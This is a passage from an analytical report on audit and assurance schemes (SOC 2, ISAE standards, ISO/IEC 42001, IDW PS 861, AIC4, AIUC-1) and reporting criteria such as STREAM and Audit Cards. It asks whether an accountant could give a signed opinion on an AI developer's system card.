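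Auditors commonly examine the design of a control in a walkthrough meeting, where staff take a sample transaction through the process and explain each step. Moschella gives an example of a control that fails at this stage. A company periodically reviews its list of users, but the database query behind the list mistakenly omits outside vendors who have access. Staff could complete every review on schedule and never notice a vendor who should have lost access. An auditor would miss the fault by only checking the reviews for signatures, but would probably find it by building the list independently.

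A Type 2 report needs more evidence, because the auditor must reach a conclusion about the whole period. For new accounts, the auditor gets a list of everyone who received access during the year, selects a sample, and asks for proof that someone approved each account before it went live. Under ISAE 3402, every item must have a chance of selection, and a selected item counts as a failure if the auditor cannot test it or find a suitable alternative procedure. Controls that worked well last year do not justify less testing this year.

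When a sampled control has failed, the auditor investigates why. The failure may be within the rate the auditor expected, or the auditor may need to do further tests. The auditor can treat the failure as unrepresentative of the other items only in circumstances that the standard describes as extremely rare, and must have a high degree of certainty to do so.

The company's internal auditors may already have tested some of the same controls. The independent auditor can use their work after checking its quality and considering how objective they are, but remains solely responsible for the opinion.

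Near the end of the engagement, management confirms its assertion in a letter to the auditor. The letter also confirms that management has provided all the relevant information and disclosed any fraud, design faults or control failures it knows about. The auditor also asks about events between the end of the period and the signing of the report. After signing, the auditor has no duty to keep testing.

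According to KPMG, some engagements take as little as twelve weeks with good preparation, and firms usually aim to issue the report 30 to 45 days after the period ends. A developer might publish the third version of a system card while an auditor on this timetable was still working on the first.

### Services that other companies run

Most providers rely on other companies for part of their service. A company that sells payroll software, for example, may keep its customers' data on a cloud host's servers. Accountants call the host a subservice organization, and management can treat it in one of two ways in the description.

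Under the inclusive method, management describes the host's relevant controls along with its own, and the auditor tests both sets. This tells readers more but requires the host's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, management states what the host does and what types of controls it expects there, such as protection of the servers against fire. The auditor does not test those controls but does examine the company's own monitoring of the host. Management can use different methods for different suppliers.

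A carve-out can leave a large gap in what the opinion covers. A payroll company with excellent software but a careless cloud host could receive a clean opinion while its customers' data is at risk. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must state that the work did not extend to the host's controls, so a careful customer would ask for the host's own report.

Customers can also be part of the system. The payroll company may rely on them to report when an employee leaves, so it can close that person's account. Management must describe this dependence, but the auditor does not check whether each customer reports departures.

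### From errors to an opinion

An auditor who finds that management has described controls it never put in place may first ask management to delete them from the description. If management refuses, the auditor has to decide how the remaining misstatement affects the opinion. This guidance comes from the AICPA's 2018 SOC 2 guide, as quoted by Unified Compliance, a database of compliance rules.

A reader may therefore see a clean opinion on a text that contained serious errors a month earlier. This is proper, because the reader relies on the corrected version, but counting only published bad opinions underestimates how many mistakes auditors find. Deleting a false statement doesn't always solve the problem. If the statement described a control that didn't exist, and the company needed that control to keep a commitment, the design is still faulty after the deletion, and the auditor gives a separate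 opinion on the design.

After gathering enough evidence, the auditor writes a short opinion. Moschella's example, for an invented company named Database Land, begins "In our opinion, in all material respects". The auditor then concludes that the description "presents Database Land's database hosting system that was designed and implemented" over a stated year, "in accordance with the description criteria".

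Each phrase limits the opinion. "In our opinion" makes it a professional judgment, which can be wrong, and "in all material respects" allows for small errors. "Designed and implemented" means the system exists as described, but not that its controls worked, which a separate opinion covers. The last phrase identifies the list the auditor used to judge the description.

In older SOC 2 reports, auditors wrote that a description "fairly presents" the system. Newer ones omit "fairly" and refer to the description criteria, although SOC 1 reports still use "fairly presents". The change probably makes little difference to the auditor's work. According to the passages that Unified Compliance quotes, auditors using the older SOC 2 guide already assessed fairness by asking whether the description met the criteria. The rule against omissions and distortions remains. Moschella explains the new wording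 as "a fair presentation of reality", and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) still refers to "fairness of the presentation".

The newer wording, "in accordance with the description criteria," makes the limits of the opinion easier to see, because a reader can check the criteria to find out what the company had to disclose and what it could leave out. A reader could take "fairly" as a general promise that the company has told the whole story.

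### Four kinds of opinion

Auditors can give four standard forms of opinion. The examples of a qualified opinion and a disclaimer in this table follow ISAE 3402, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Opinion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | No material misstatement remains. | The description contains a misspelt product name but is otherwise accurate. |
| Qualified | The description is sound except for a specific material problem. | Management claims that passwords protect the system, but two of its four applications don't use them. |
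| Adverse | Misstatements are so serious and widespread that the description as a whole is misleading. | Management describes a security programme that it has planned but never set up. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion, usually because important evidence is missing. | Management refuses to confirm in writing that it has given the auditor all the relevant information. |

An auditor who is missing some evidence can sometimes qualify the opinion instead of disclaiming it. In one of the standard's model reports, a computer error deleted several months of records for a control that checks loan payments. The auditor cannot test the control for those months, so the auditor qualifies the opinion on that point alone. A disclaimer would be appropriate if the missing evidence could affect the whole conclusion.

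Another model report shows why the separate opinions matter. A programming error stops the same kind of control from working for part of the period. Management discloses the failure, so its description is accurate on this point, but the auditor qualifies the opinion because the control did not achieve its purpose. A system card could likewise be accurate about a safeguard that often fails.

### How much confidence the opinion carries

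SOC 2 auditors aim for reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), an industry body for audit firms, describes this as a high but not absolute level, the same as in an audit of financial statements. This level is not defined as a percentage, and an auditor who follows every rule can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

Limited assurance is a lower level of assurance, given in an engagement that American accountants call a review. The auditor does less work and states the conclusion in a negative form, saying that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the description needs a material change. The strength of this conclusion depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked, though to a casual reader it may sound almost as good as a positive opinion.

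The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* distinguishes an examination from a review by the amount of evidence, not its kind. In a review, the auditor mostly asks questions and analyses figures for anything that looks odd. Questions alone are not enough, so if there are no figures to analyse, the auditor has to find some other procedure. This would probably be a problem for a limited-assurance review of a system description, which is mostly prose.

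Some engagements provide no assurance. Under AT-C 215, an accountant carries out specific procedures that the parties have chosen and reports the findings without an opinion. The Center for Audit Quality notes that contracts sometimes demand an "audit" when the parties would accept this kind of report. If a developer hired an accountant to check ten scores in a system card against their source records, the accountant might report that nine match. That would be useful, but a reader could not treat it as an opinion on the card.

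### Who may use the report

A SOC 2 report is only for the company and certain readers who understand the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Prospective customers may qualify too. These readers must already know how the service interacts with their own systems, what risks could prevent it from meeting its commitments, and how the controls address those risks. Someone without this knowledge could overlook a carve-out or assume the opinion covers more than it does.

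SOC 3 is a general-use report for everyone else, covering the same five categories. It leaves out the detailed account of the auditor's tests and results, so the public gets a conclusion with much less of the evidence. An auditor giving an opinion on a system card would face the same tension, since the card is public and many of its readers are not experts.

### International standards and a report on a whole programme

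Outside the United States, the general standard for this kind of work is ISAE 3000. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes it and recognises both reasonable and limited assurance under it. Some 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent in 2021, according to a report cited in FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. Judging by that article's title, a new standard is replacing ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports.

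ISAE 3402 is narrower, covering only controls likely to matter to customers' financial reporting, and only at reasonable assurance. Moore Kingston Smith's *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained* treats a Type 2 report under ISAE 3402 as equivalent to a SOC 1 Type 2 report. For controls over privacy or general security, an auditor would use ISAE 3000 and could borrow guidance from ISAE 3402. So the closest international counterpart to SOC 2 is an ISAE 3000 engagement, even though ISAE 3402 looks more similar.

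In 2017, the AICPA also created SOC for Cybersecurity, which examines an organisation's whole programme for managing cyber risk. SOC 2 usually covers one system that provides a service. The main differences appear in *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*:

| | SOC 2 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Companies that provide services to others | Any organisation |
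| Subject | Usually one system and its controls | Usually the whole cyber risk programme |
| Criteria for the description | DC 200 | DC 100, or other suitable criteria |
| Controls run by another company | Management may carve them out | Management must include them |
| Intended readers | Specified, knowledgeable parties | The general public |

Management again writes a description and an assertion. The auditor then gives one opinion on the description and another on whether the controls achieved the organisation's cybersecurity objectives. This report is a better precedent for a system card than SOC 2 in two respects. Its readers include the public, and the company can't exclude a control by outsourcing it. The option to use other suitable criteria also shows that the AICPA's list doesn't have to be the only one.

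### Proposed changes in 2026

The AICPA is revising both the general attestation standards and the criteria for SOC 2, in separate projects.

The first project began with a draft on 26 February 2026, followed by related amendments on 25 March. Comments on both closed on 30 June. The February draft would revise AT-C 105, AT-C 205 and the standard for reviews, AT-C 210, and add two standards for reports on sustainability. If the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, so they are unlikely to affect opinions on AI documents soon.

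The Journal of Accountancy gives as reasons for the revision the growth in companies' non-financial reporting on sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. It does not list AI among those reasons. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% had a third party give assurance on at least part of it.

Several of the proposed rules would nevertheless apply to an examination of an AI developer's description. The auditor would have to assess the risk of misstatement in more detail and pay closer attention to fraud. The draft gives examples of how information could be wrong, such as describing something that doesn't exist, leaving something out, or giving inaccurate figures. It also adds requirements for using the work of management's specialists and, in an examination, for using information that someone else has already reported on. Both would matter for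 a system card, because developers rely on their own experts and on outside testers for many of the results.

The AICPA's second project, which covers the Trust Services Criteria, does address AI. Umesh (2026) reported on 29 October, in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer necessary, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. New "points of focus" would cover AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), management of training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

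Points of focus help companies and auditors apply a criterion, but they are not criteria themselves. In 2022, the AICPA updated the points of focus without changing the Trust Services Criteria (EY, 2022). The proposed AI material also belongs to the criteria for controls, and Umesh reports no change to DC 200. A provider might therefore have to consider its controls against data poisoning more carefully and describe them in its SOC 2 report. But none of the nine description criteria in DC 200 would require it to publish a model's test results or explain how it ran the tests.

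## Which existing audits and certificates cover AI developers, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outside firms to examine parts of their business, mostly because corporate customers want proof that a supplier will protect their data. Two German schemes deal with AI more directly, as does one that the American accounting profession is now piloting with a start-up that insures AI agents. But no accounting firm appears to have published a signed opinion on a system card from a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). A private opinion could exist, since companies often limit who sees an auditor's report. Outside groups such as METR have published reviews of developers' risk reports, but those are not opinions under an assurance standard.

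### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

In 2025, OpenAI's trust portal, where it shares security documents with customers, listed a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its ChatGPT products for businesses and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Anthropic's portal also listed a SOC 2 report. Both reports cover services that handle customers' data, and in each an accounting firm gives a signed opinion on whether the service's controls meet the Trust Services Criteria.

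A SOC 2 report could cover a few of the statements in a system card. Anthropic's September card, for example, mentions access controls that govern who is exempt from its classifiers. A SOC 2 auditor would test those controls if management had described them as a way of meeting a commitment to customers. If management had described only staff passwords, encryption and backups, the auditor would have no reason to test the exemption controls. The public usually can't find out which controls management described, because SOC 2 reports go only to certain readers.

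A SOC 2 report does not cover a model's test results. One of the optional SOC 2 categories, processing integrity, concerns complete and accurate processing, but a service can deliver a question to the model and return the whole answer without a fault even when the answer is wrong. According to Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, SOC reports focus on IT controls and cannot validate a model's accuracy. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, has an interest in saying so because it sells another service for that purpose, but the nine description criteria for SOC 2 support its claim.

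ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how companies manage AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a firm that provides both SOC reports and ISO certificates, had certified it against the standard. Schellman (2026) says it was the first body that ANAB, an American accreditation board, approved to issue these certificates.

To qualify, a company must set a policy for AI, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself regularly and correct what it finds. An annex lists more specific controls, including several that resemble the contents of a system card: deciding how to test systems, keeping technical documentation, and giving users the information they need. The company also writes a statement of which controls apply to it and why. The certifier reviews these documents and then checks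 whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit each year in between.

The certifier checks whether the company has a sound procedure for informing users, not whether a particular sentence is true. It might treat an error like OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores for Astra as a sign that nobody was checking results before publication, and ask the company to fix that. It would not recalculate the scores, and a company could keep its certificate through several such errors if it dealt with each one properly. Readers also get much less information than a SOC 2 customer does, because the certificate gives the scope and dates but not the certifier's tests or their results.

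### Germany's auditing standard and cloud criteria

In March 2023, the IDW, Germany's institute of public auditors, issued IDW PS 861, a standard for examining AI systems. It covers voluntary engagements outside the audit of a company's accounts and follows the international standard ISAE 3000. A German public auditor signs the report.

Management describes the AI system and the measures it takes to meet four groups of criteria: ethical and legal requirements, traceability (whether people can follow how the system reaches its results), IT security, and performance. The system here includes the data, the model, the application around it, the computers it runs on, and the company's arrangements for governing and monitoring it. The auditor can examine only whether the measures are suitable and in place, or also test whether they worked over a period, much like the distinction between Type 1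 and Type 2 reports.

IDW PS 861 shows that an accounting profession can audit an AI system with its ordinary methods. An auditor could use it to check some of a system card's contents, including performance figures and safeguards, if management put them in its description. The four groups are broad, so the company and the auditor have to agree on what they mean for the system in question. For software that detects fraudulent invoices, the company might undertake to catch a certain share of them, and the auditor could check its records against that figure, but a general-purpose model has no single task to set a target for. The standard also contains nothing specific on the most consequential tests in a modern system card, such as those for weapons knowledge or for a model acting against its overseers.

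In 2021, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, published a narrower set of criteria, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), for machine-learning services that run in the cloud. It builds on C5, the agency's general security criteria for cloud providers, and adds criteria on security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. The provider writes a system description, an independent auditor examines it and the related controls under ISAE 3000, and the result is again a Type 1 or Type 2 report.

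Of the schemes in use, AIC4 is the closest to an opinion on a system card, because it combines a description by management, published AI criteria and a signed opinion. However, AIC4 lets providers set their own performance requirements. If a provider requires its image classifier to be right 95% of the time, the auditor looks for evidence that the provider tested the classifier against that requirement and acted when the results fell short. The auditor's conclusion is about how the provider runs the service. A system card's reader wants to know whether the 95% figure is correct, which model achieved it, and under what conditions. An AIC4 auditor would see much of the evidence for this but would not give an opinion on the published scores.

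The catalogue also predates ChatGPT. It was written for services with a defined task, and a developer could meet every criterion and still leave out the dangerous-capability tests that take up much of a system card today.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants' new offering

The American scheme AIUC-1 covers AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than fifty controls under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

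According to Sensiba (2026), the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter, which is sensible because these products change quickly. AIUC also decides who may act as an auditor. Before it gave Sensiba full accreditation, it watched the firm audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service.

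Each certificate covers a particular agent. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certified companies, and holds a certificate itself. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an internal tool that interviews staff by voice and writes up their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

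AIUC-1 covers what Staufer found missing from most developers' documentation. It tests the finished agent, with its tools and permissions, and a customer choosing an agent probably learns more from that than from the model's system card. But the tests produce new results rather than verify the ones a developer has published. OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. If AIUC attacked an agent that runs on Astra and got a lower figure, OpenAI's could still be correct, because the two tests would have used different attacks on different systems. A matching figure would not prove that OpenAI had reported its own test accurately either.

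*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises three objections to the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents, tools and data flows the audit covers. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. SOC 2 has both features too, and the article warns that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The third objection, which is specific to AIUC-1, is that AIUC writes the criteria, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The article compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

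AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would pay for losses on agents they had wrongly certified. The argument has some merit, because rating agencies, by contrast, lost no money directly when a bond failed. But the incentive applies only to harms that the policy covers. If a vendor describes its agent inaccurately and no insured loss results, AIUC pays nothing. Other endorsements of the scheme are also less independent than they look. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public registry of security credentials, added AIUC-1 certificates to the registry in June, but according to Schellman, the alliance had helped to develop AIUC-1.

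Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the AICPA and AIUC had created a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, says the certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

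Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because each covers something the other lacks. SOC 2 includes management's description of the service and an accounting firm's signed opinion, but covers little of how an agent behaves, which AIUC-1 tests. Together, they would still miss most of a system card. The accounting firm would examine management's description and AIUC would attack the agent, but neither would check the developer's published test results against its records unless the partners added new description criteria. "Business risk" is also narrower than the risks in a frontier developer's card. A bank wants to know whether an agent will leak its customers' data, but may have no commercial reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

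### What accounting firms sell

Accountants have argued for some time that they should do this work. In July 2025, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a joint report, *Closing the AI trust gap*, which NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) summarises. The report defines assurance over AI systems and identifies engagements that accountants could lead. CPA Canada's accompanying press release, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), presents accountants as "uniquely positioned" for the job. Both bodies represent accountants, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

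It is less clear how much of this work firms were doing. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that many already offered AI-related services, including assessments of risk and of a system's impact on people. Yet the press release, as quoted in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, acknowledged that many were "still exploring AI assurance as a service". Both can be true, because a firm that helps a client assess its AI risks is giving advice and does not issue an opinion to outside readers.

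The large firms' announcements have the same ambiguity. In June 2025, PwC launched "Assurance for AI", a set of "independent assurance and other related services" intended to give businesses confidence that their AI operates responsibly and transparently (PwC, 2025). Like "takes security seriously", "responsibly" is too vague to be a suitable criterion by itself, so any formal opinion would need more specific criteria.

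KPMG's offer is more specific. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, KPMG will attest to AI systems against frameworks including SOC, FedRAMP (the American government's security programme for cloud services), SWIFT (for banks' payment messages) and HITRUST (which began in health care). All of these deal mainly with security and data handling. KPMG also sells model risk assessments and hands-on testing, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*, but those might not end in a signed opinion.

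Sensiba sells agreed-upon procedures engagements for AI. The resulting reports list findings but give no opinion, so readers have to decide whether the client chose the right checks.

All of these services also depend on access to the relevant software and records. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let anyone examine their proprietary software to see whether it is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. A bank that hires an accountant to examine its AI can share its own records but not those of the company that trained the model.

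### Proposals from researchers

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing. In a criterion audit, an outside auditor compares evidence from the company with criteria set in advance and reports a conclusion for people outside the company. Their worked example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. They show how to turn the law's requirements into criteria that an auditor can apply.

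Local Law 144 is easier to audit against than a system card because it covers one kind of product, and much of what it requires is a comparison of how often the tool selects people from different groups. A system card makes hundreds of claims about one model, and most have no legal text behind them. A criterion audit can use almost any suitable list of criteria, so it would work for a system card once someone wrote them. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits, warn that financial auditing relies on a system of safeguards against poor work, which AI auditing has barely begun to build.

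DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, from the Data Science for Social Good programme, is a template for the document that an auditor would sign. It borrows some of its language from accountants, including a section headed "Basis for Opinion" that states who is responsible for what and that the assurance team must be independent. Where a financial auditor chooses among four forms of opinion, the template provides four ratings:

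| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team did not get enough access to evaluate the system. |
| 2 | The team got enough access, and the system falls short of the industry's baseline. |
| 3 | The system meets the baseline, but the team lacks evidence that it meets best practice. |
| 4 | The system meets best practice and the state of the art. |

The team gives one rating for the whole system and another for each of five stages, from defining the problem to deployment and monitoring. It supports these ratings with a larger grid of individual topics, scoring each topic's process and outputs separately from "lagging" to "industry leading". Under testing, for example, it scores the design of the experiments and the conclusions the company drew from them. The report ends with recommendations for raising the low scores.

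The first rating is a good idea because, like an auditor's disclaimer, it would prevent a developer that withheld its records from receiving a report that looked like a mild pass. The other ratings depend on terms such as "best practices", which two competent teams could easily interpret differently. The process scores also come from interviews, and documents are used only for the outputs. An auditor working under ISAE 3402 could not rely on interviews alone.

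*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the paper behind the template, describes two early trials, one on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and the other on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. The researchers also interviewed experts about the design. They report early evidence that the process is usable in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. Both tools have a single, defined purpose, and two trials can't show whether another team would have given the same ratings. The template also treats documentation as evidence about the system. A developer whose system card contained several errors might get a lower rating under one heading, but the overall opinion would still be about how well it built the model.

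### A buyer that reviews the supplier's card

Powell and Oswald (2024) make the system card central in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They ask how the country's security agencies should decide whether to use AI built by a supplier. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with eleven industry representatives.

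One proposal is a system card with a fixed template, which the supplier and the agency would ideally complete together. The template covers the system's purpose, legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethical questions. It also includes some requirements to revisit later. Companion guidance would explain what evidence is sufficient for each entry, drawing on a list of approved techniques such as red teaming (simulated attacks). The agency's own reviewers would then assess the completed card, and the contract could require the supplier to disclose more.

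This design addresses two weaknesses of a published system card. The customer decides what the card must contain, so a supplier can't quietly omit an awkward section, and the customer can ask for the evidence behind a statement before signing the contract. Powell and Oswald acknowledge that a supplier may control the whole project and have more bargaining power, and that an agency with no relationship to the supplier would have to gather all the evidence itself. An agency that wanted to use a leading commercial model could easily be in that position.

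The review would not be independent assurance in the accountant's sense, because the agency would be both the reviewer and the reader. This is less of a problem for the agency, which has every reason to want the truth, than for everyone else. The agency asks whether a system suits its own mission, may have to keep the answer secret, and has no duty to give the public an opinion. Powell and Oswald illustrated the framework only with hypothetical cases and recommended that agencies and suppliers try it on real ones.

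### How the schemes match a card's statements

The table compares each scheme with the five kinds of statement in a system card. "Process" means the scheme covers whether the company has a relevant procedure, but does not establish that a particular statement is true. "If included" means the reviewer would examine the statement only if management put it in the description or the chosen criteria called for it.

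| Scheme | Who signs or decides | Which model this is | How a test was run | What the test found | Which safeguards operate | Conclusion about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Accounting firm | In part, as a component of the service | No | No | If included | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | No | Process | No | Process | Process |
| IDW PS 861 | German public auditor | Yes | If included | If included | If included | If included, but the criteria give little help |
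| AIC4 | Independent auditor under ISAE 3000 | Yes, for the cloud service | Process | Process, against the provider's own targets | Yes, for security and robustness | Process |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, using an auditor's evidence | Yes, for the agent in scope | No; AIUC runs its own tests | No; AIUC reports its own results | Yes, for the agent | No |
| AICPA and AIUC pilot | Accounting firm for the SOC 2 part | Yes, for the agent in scope | No; AIUC runs its own tests | No; AIUC reports its own results | Yes, for the agent | No |
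| Criterion audit (proposal) | Independent auditor | If included | If included | If included | If included | If included |
| DSSG template (prototype) | Independent assurance team | Yes | Rated for quality | Rated for quality | Rated for quality | Rated for quality |
| Turing Institute card (proposal) | The buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the buyer's own use |

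## Against what criteria could a system card be judged?

Several of these schemes could cover a system card's test results, but only if someone first wrote criteria for judging those results. Suppose a developer states in its card that it "thoroughly" tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks. One auditor might be satisfied by records of forty tests, while another might object that nobody gave the model a debugger. Without a definition of "thoroughly", neither auditor would be wrong, and the audit opinion would depend on which one the developer had hired.

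The audit firm BABL AI points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, already suits unusual subjects like AI. The standard allows a separate technical expert to measure the subject against the criteria, so outside testers could fill that role. The firm thinks AI assurance still lacks the right content.

Respondents to a public consultation by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), held before its 2024 report on AI accountability, disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on all the criteria, according to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). NTIA concluded that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, limits and governance controls. An opinion on a system card would be an audit of this minimal kind, so it needs criteria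 for describing a model, which are easier to write than criteria for judging whether a model is trustworthy.

### Five tests of a criterion

ISAE 3000 sets five tests for criteria. American standards group them under four headings, with much the same effect. The examples are invented.

| Test | What it requires | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps readers make decisions. | "The card states how many employees worked on the tests." |
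| Completeness | The criteria do not leave out anything likely to affect those decisions. | "The card gives the score on every cyber test," with no rule about stating whether safeguards were on. |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. | "The developer made a strong effort to get the model's best performance." |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias. | "The card reports each test on which the model is safer than its predecessor." |
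| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the result. | "The card reports pass@10," with no explanation that this is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries. |

Reliability is probably the hardest criterion for a system card to meet, because much of what readers want to know, such as whether the developer tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability, is a matter of degree.

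### Two checklists for reporting tests

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of the background that readers need to interpret an AI test. They reviewed 25 earlier papers and interviewed ten experts. They use "auditors" to mean the people who test the model, whom an accountant would call evaluators. The checklist covers six kinds of information, and a report should also explain its authors' choices, assumptions and limitations. The researchers then used a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) to score 20 reports on leading models, which developers and outside bodies published between 2023 and 2025.

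| Kind of information | Example of what to report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Their expertise in the subject | 0.75 |
| What they tested | The version of the system, and anything they excluded | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | The method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Whether safeguards were on, and how much time they had | 0.35 |
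| Integrity | How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and none did so comprehensively. Three gave some information about integrity, but mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison rather than the evaluators. None of the 20 stated what change to the model would make the results out of date. Practice varied even within one company, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

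These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. The newest report in the survey dates from February 2025, so the averages may not apply to today's much longer cards.

Two auditors would agree on many of the checklist's answers, such as whether the evaluators' pay depended on the results, which they could look up in a contract. They could easily disagree about whether the evaluators had enough time for comprehensive testing. Staufer and colleagues also intend the checklist as a flexible guide, and not every question applies to every test, so an auditor could not automatically treat a missing answer as an error. They acknowledge that readers would still struggle to verify what a card discloses, which an auditor could do for them.

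STREAM, the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three companies' reports, is closer to what an auditor needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its authors came from institutions including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research group GovAI and Stanford. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation (the effort to get the model's best performance), results, comparison scores and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as separate rules for human and automatic grading, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

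Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. One criterion concerns what a test can show. To meet the minimum, the developer must state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether it set them before running the test. In the sample answer, the developer commits in advance to treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and more testing would be needed. An auditor could check most of this against dated records.

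McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers using their standard, STREAM, to reach similar conclusions in most cases. They asked five people to score two model reports with a late draft, then clarified the wording. When Reed and colleagues later applied the finished standard, they still found some subjective judgment unavoidable and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. All three had helped write STREAM. Accountants who had not worked on it would presumably disagree more often, especially over whether a developer had described its elicitation in "sufficient detail".

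STREAM is also deliberately narrow. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though it suggests that extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy. It does not fully cover red teaming or studies of how much a model helps human participants. Because it assesses only the reporting, a badly flawed test can score full marks if the developer describes it well. This is reasonable for description criteria. A more serious gap is that the test-by-test criteria apply only to tests that appear in a report, so a developer that left out an awkward test altogether would apparently lose no points.

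### Standards for evaluators and standards in draft

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical account of who funds these organisations. The forum's chair is Conrad Stosz of the non-profit Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

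The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out similar conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. No frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its methods, its findings, the nature of its access and the broader terms of the work.

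Two auditors could read the contract and agree on whether payment depended on the findings, but they might disagree about what counts as "significant" business unless someone set a figure. Even a criterion that auditors apply consistently can be incomplete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If he is right, two auditors could both pass an evaluator who was about to join the developer.

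These conditions concern the evaluator, so they could not serve as the main criteria for a developer's card. They would be useful for judging the card's statements about outside testing. A card that cited an outside group's findings would have to state what access the group had and on what terms it worked.

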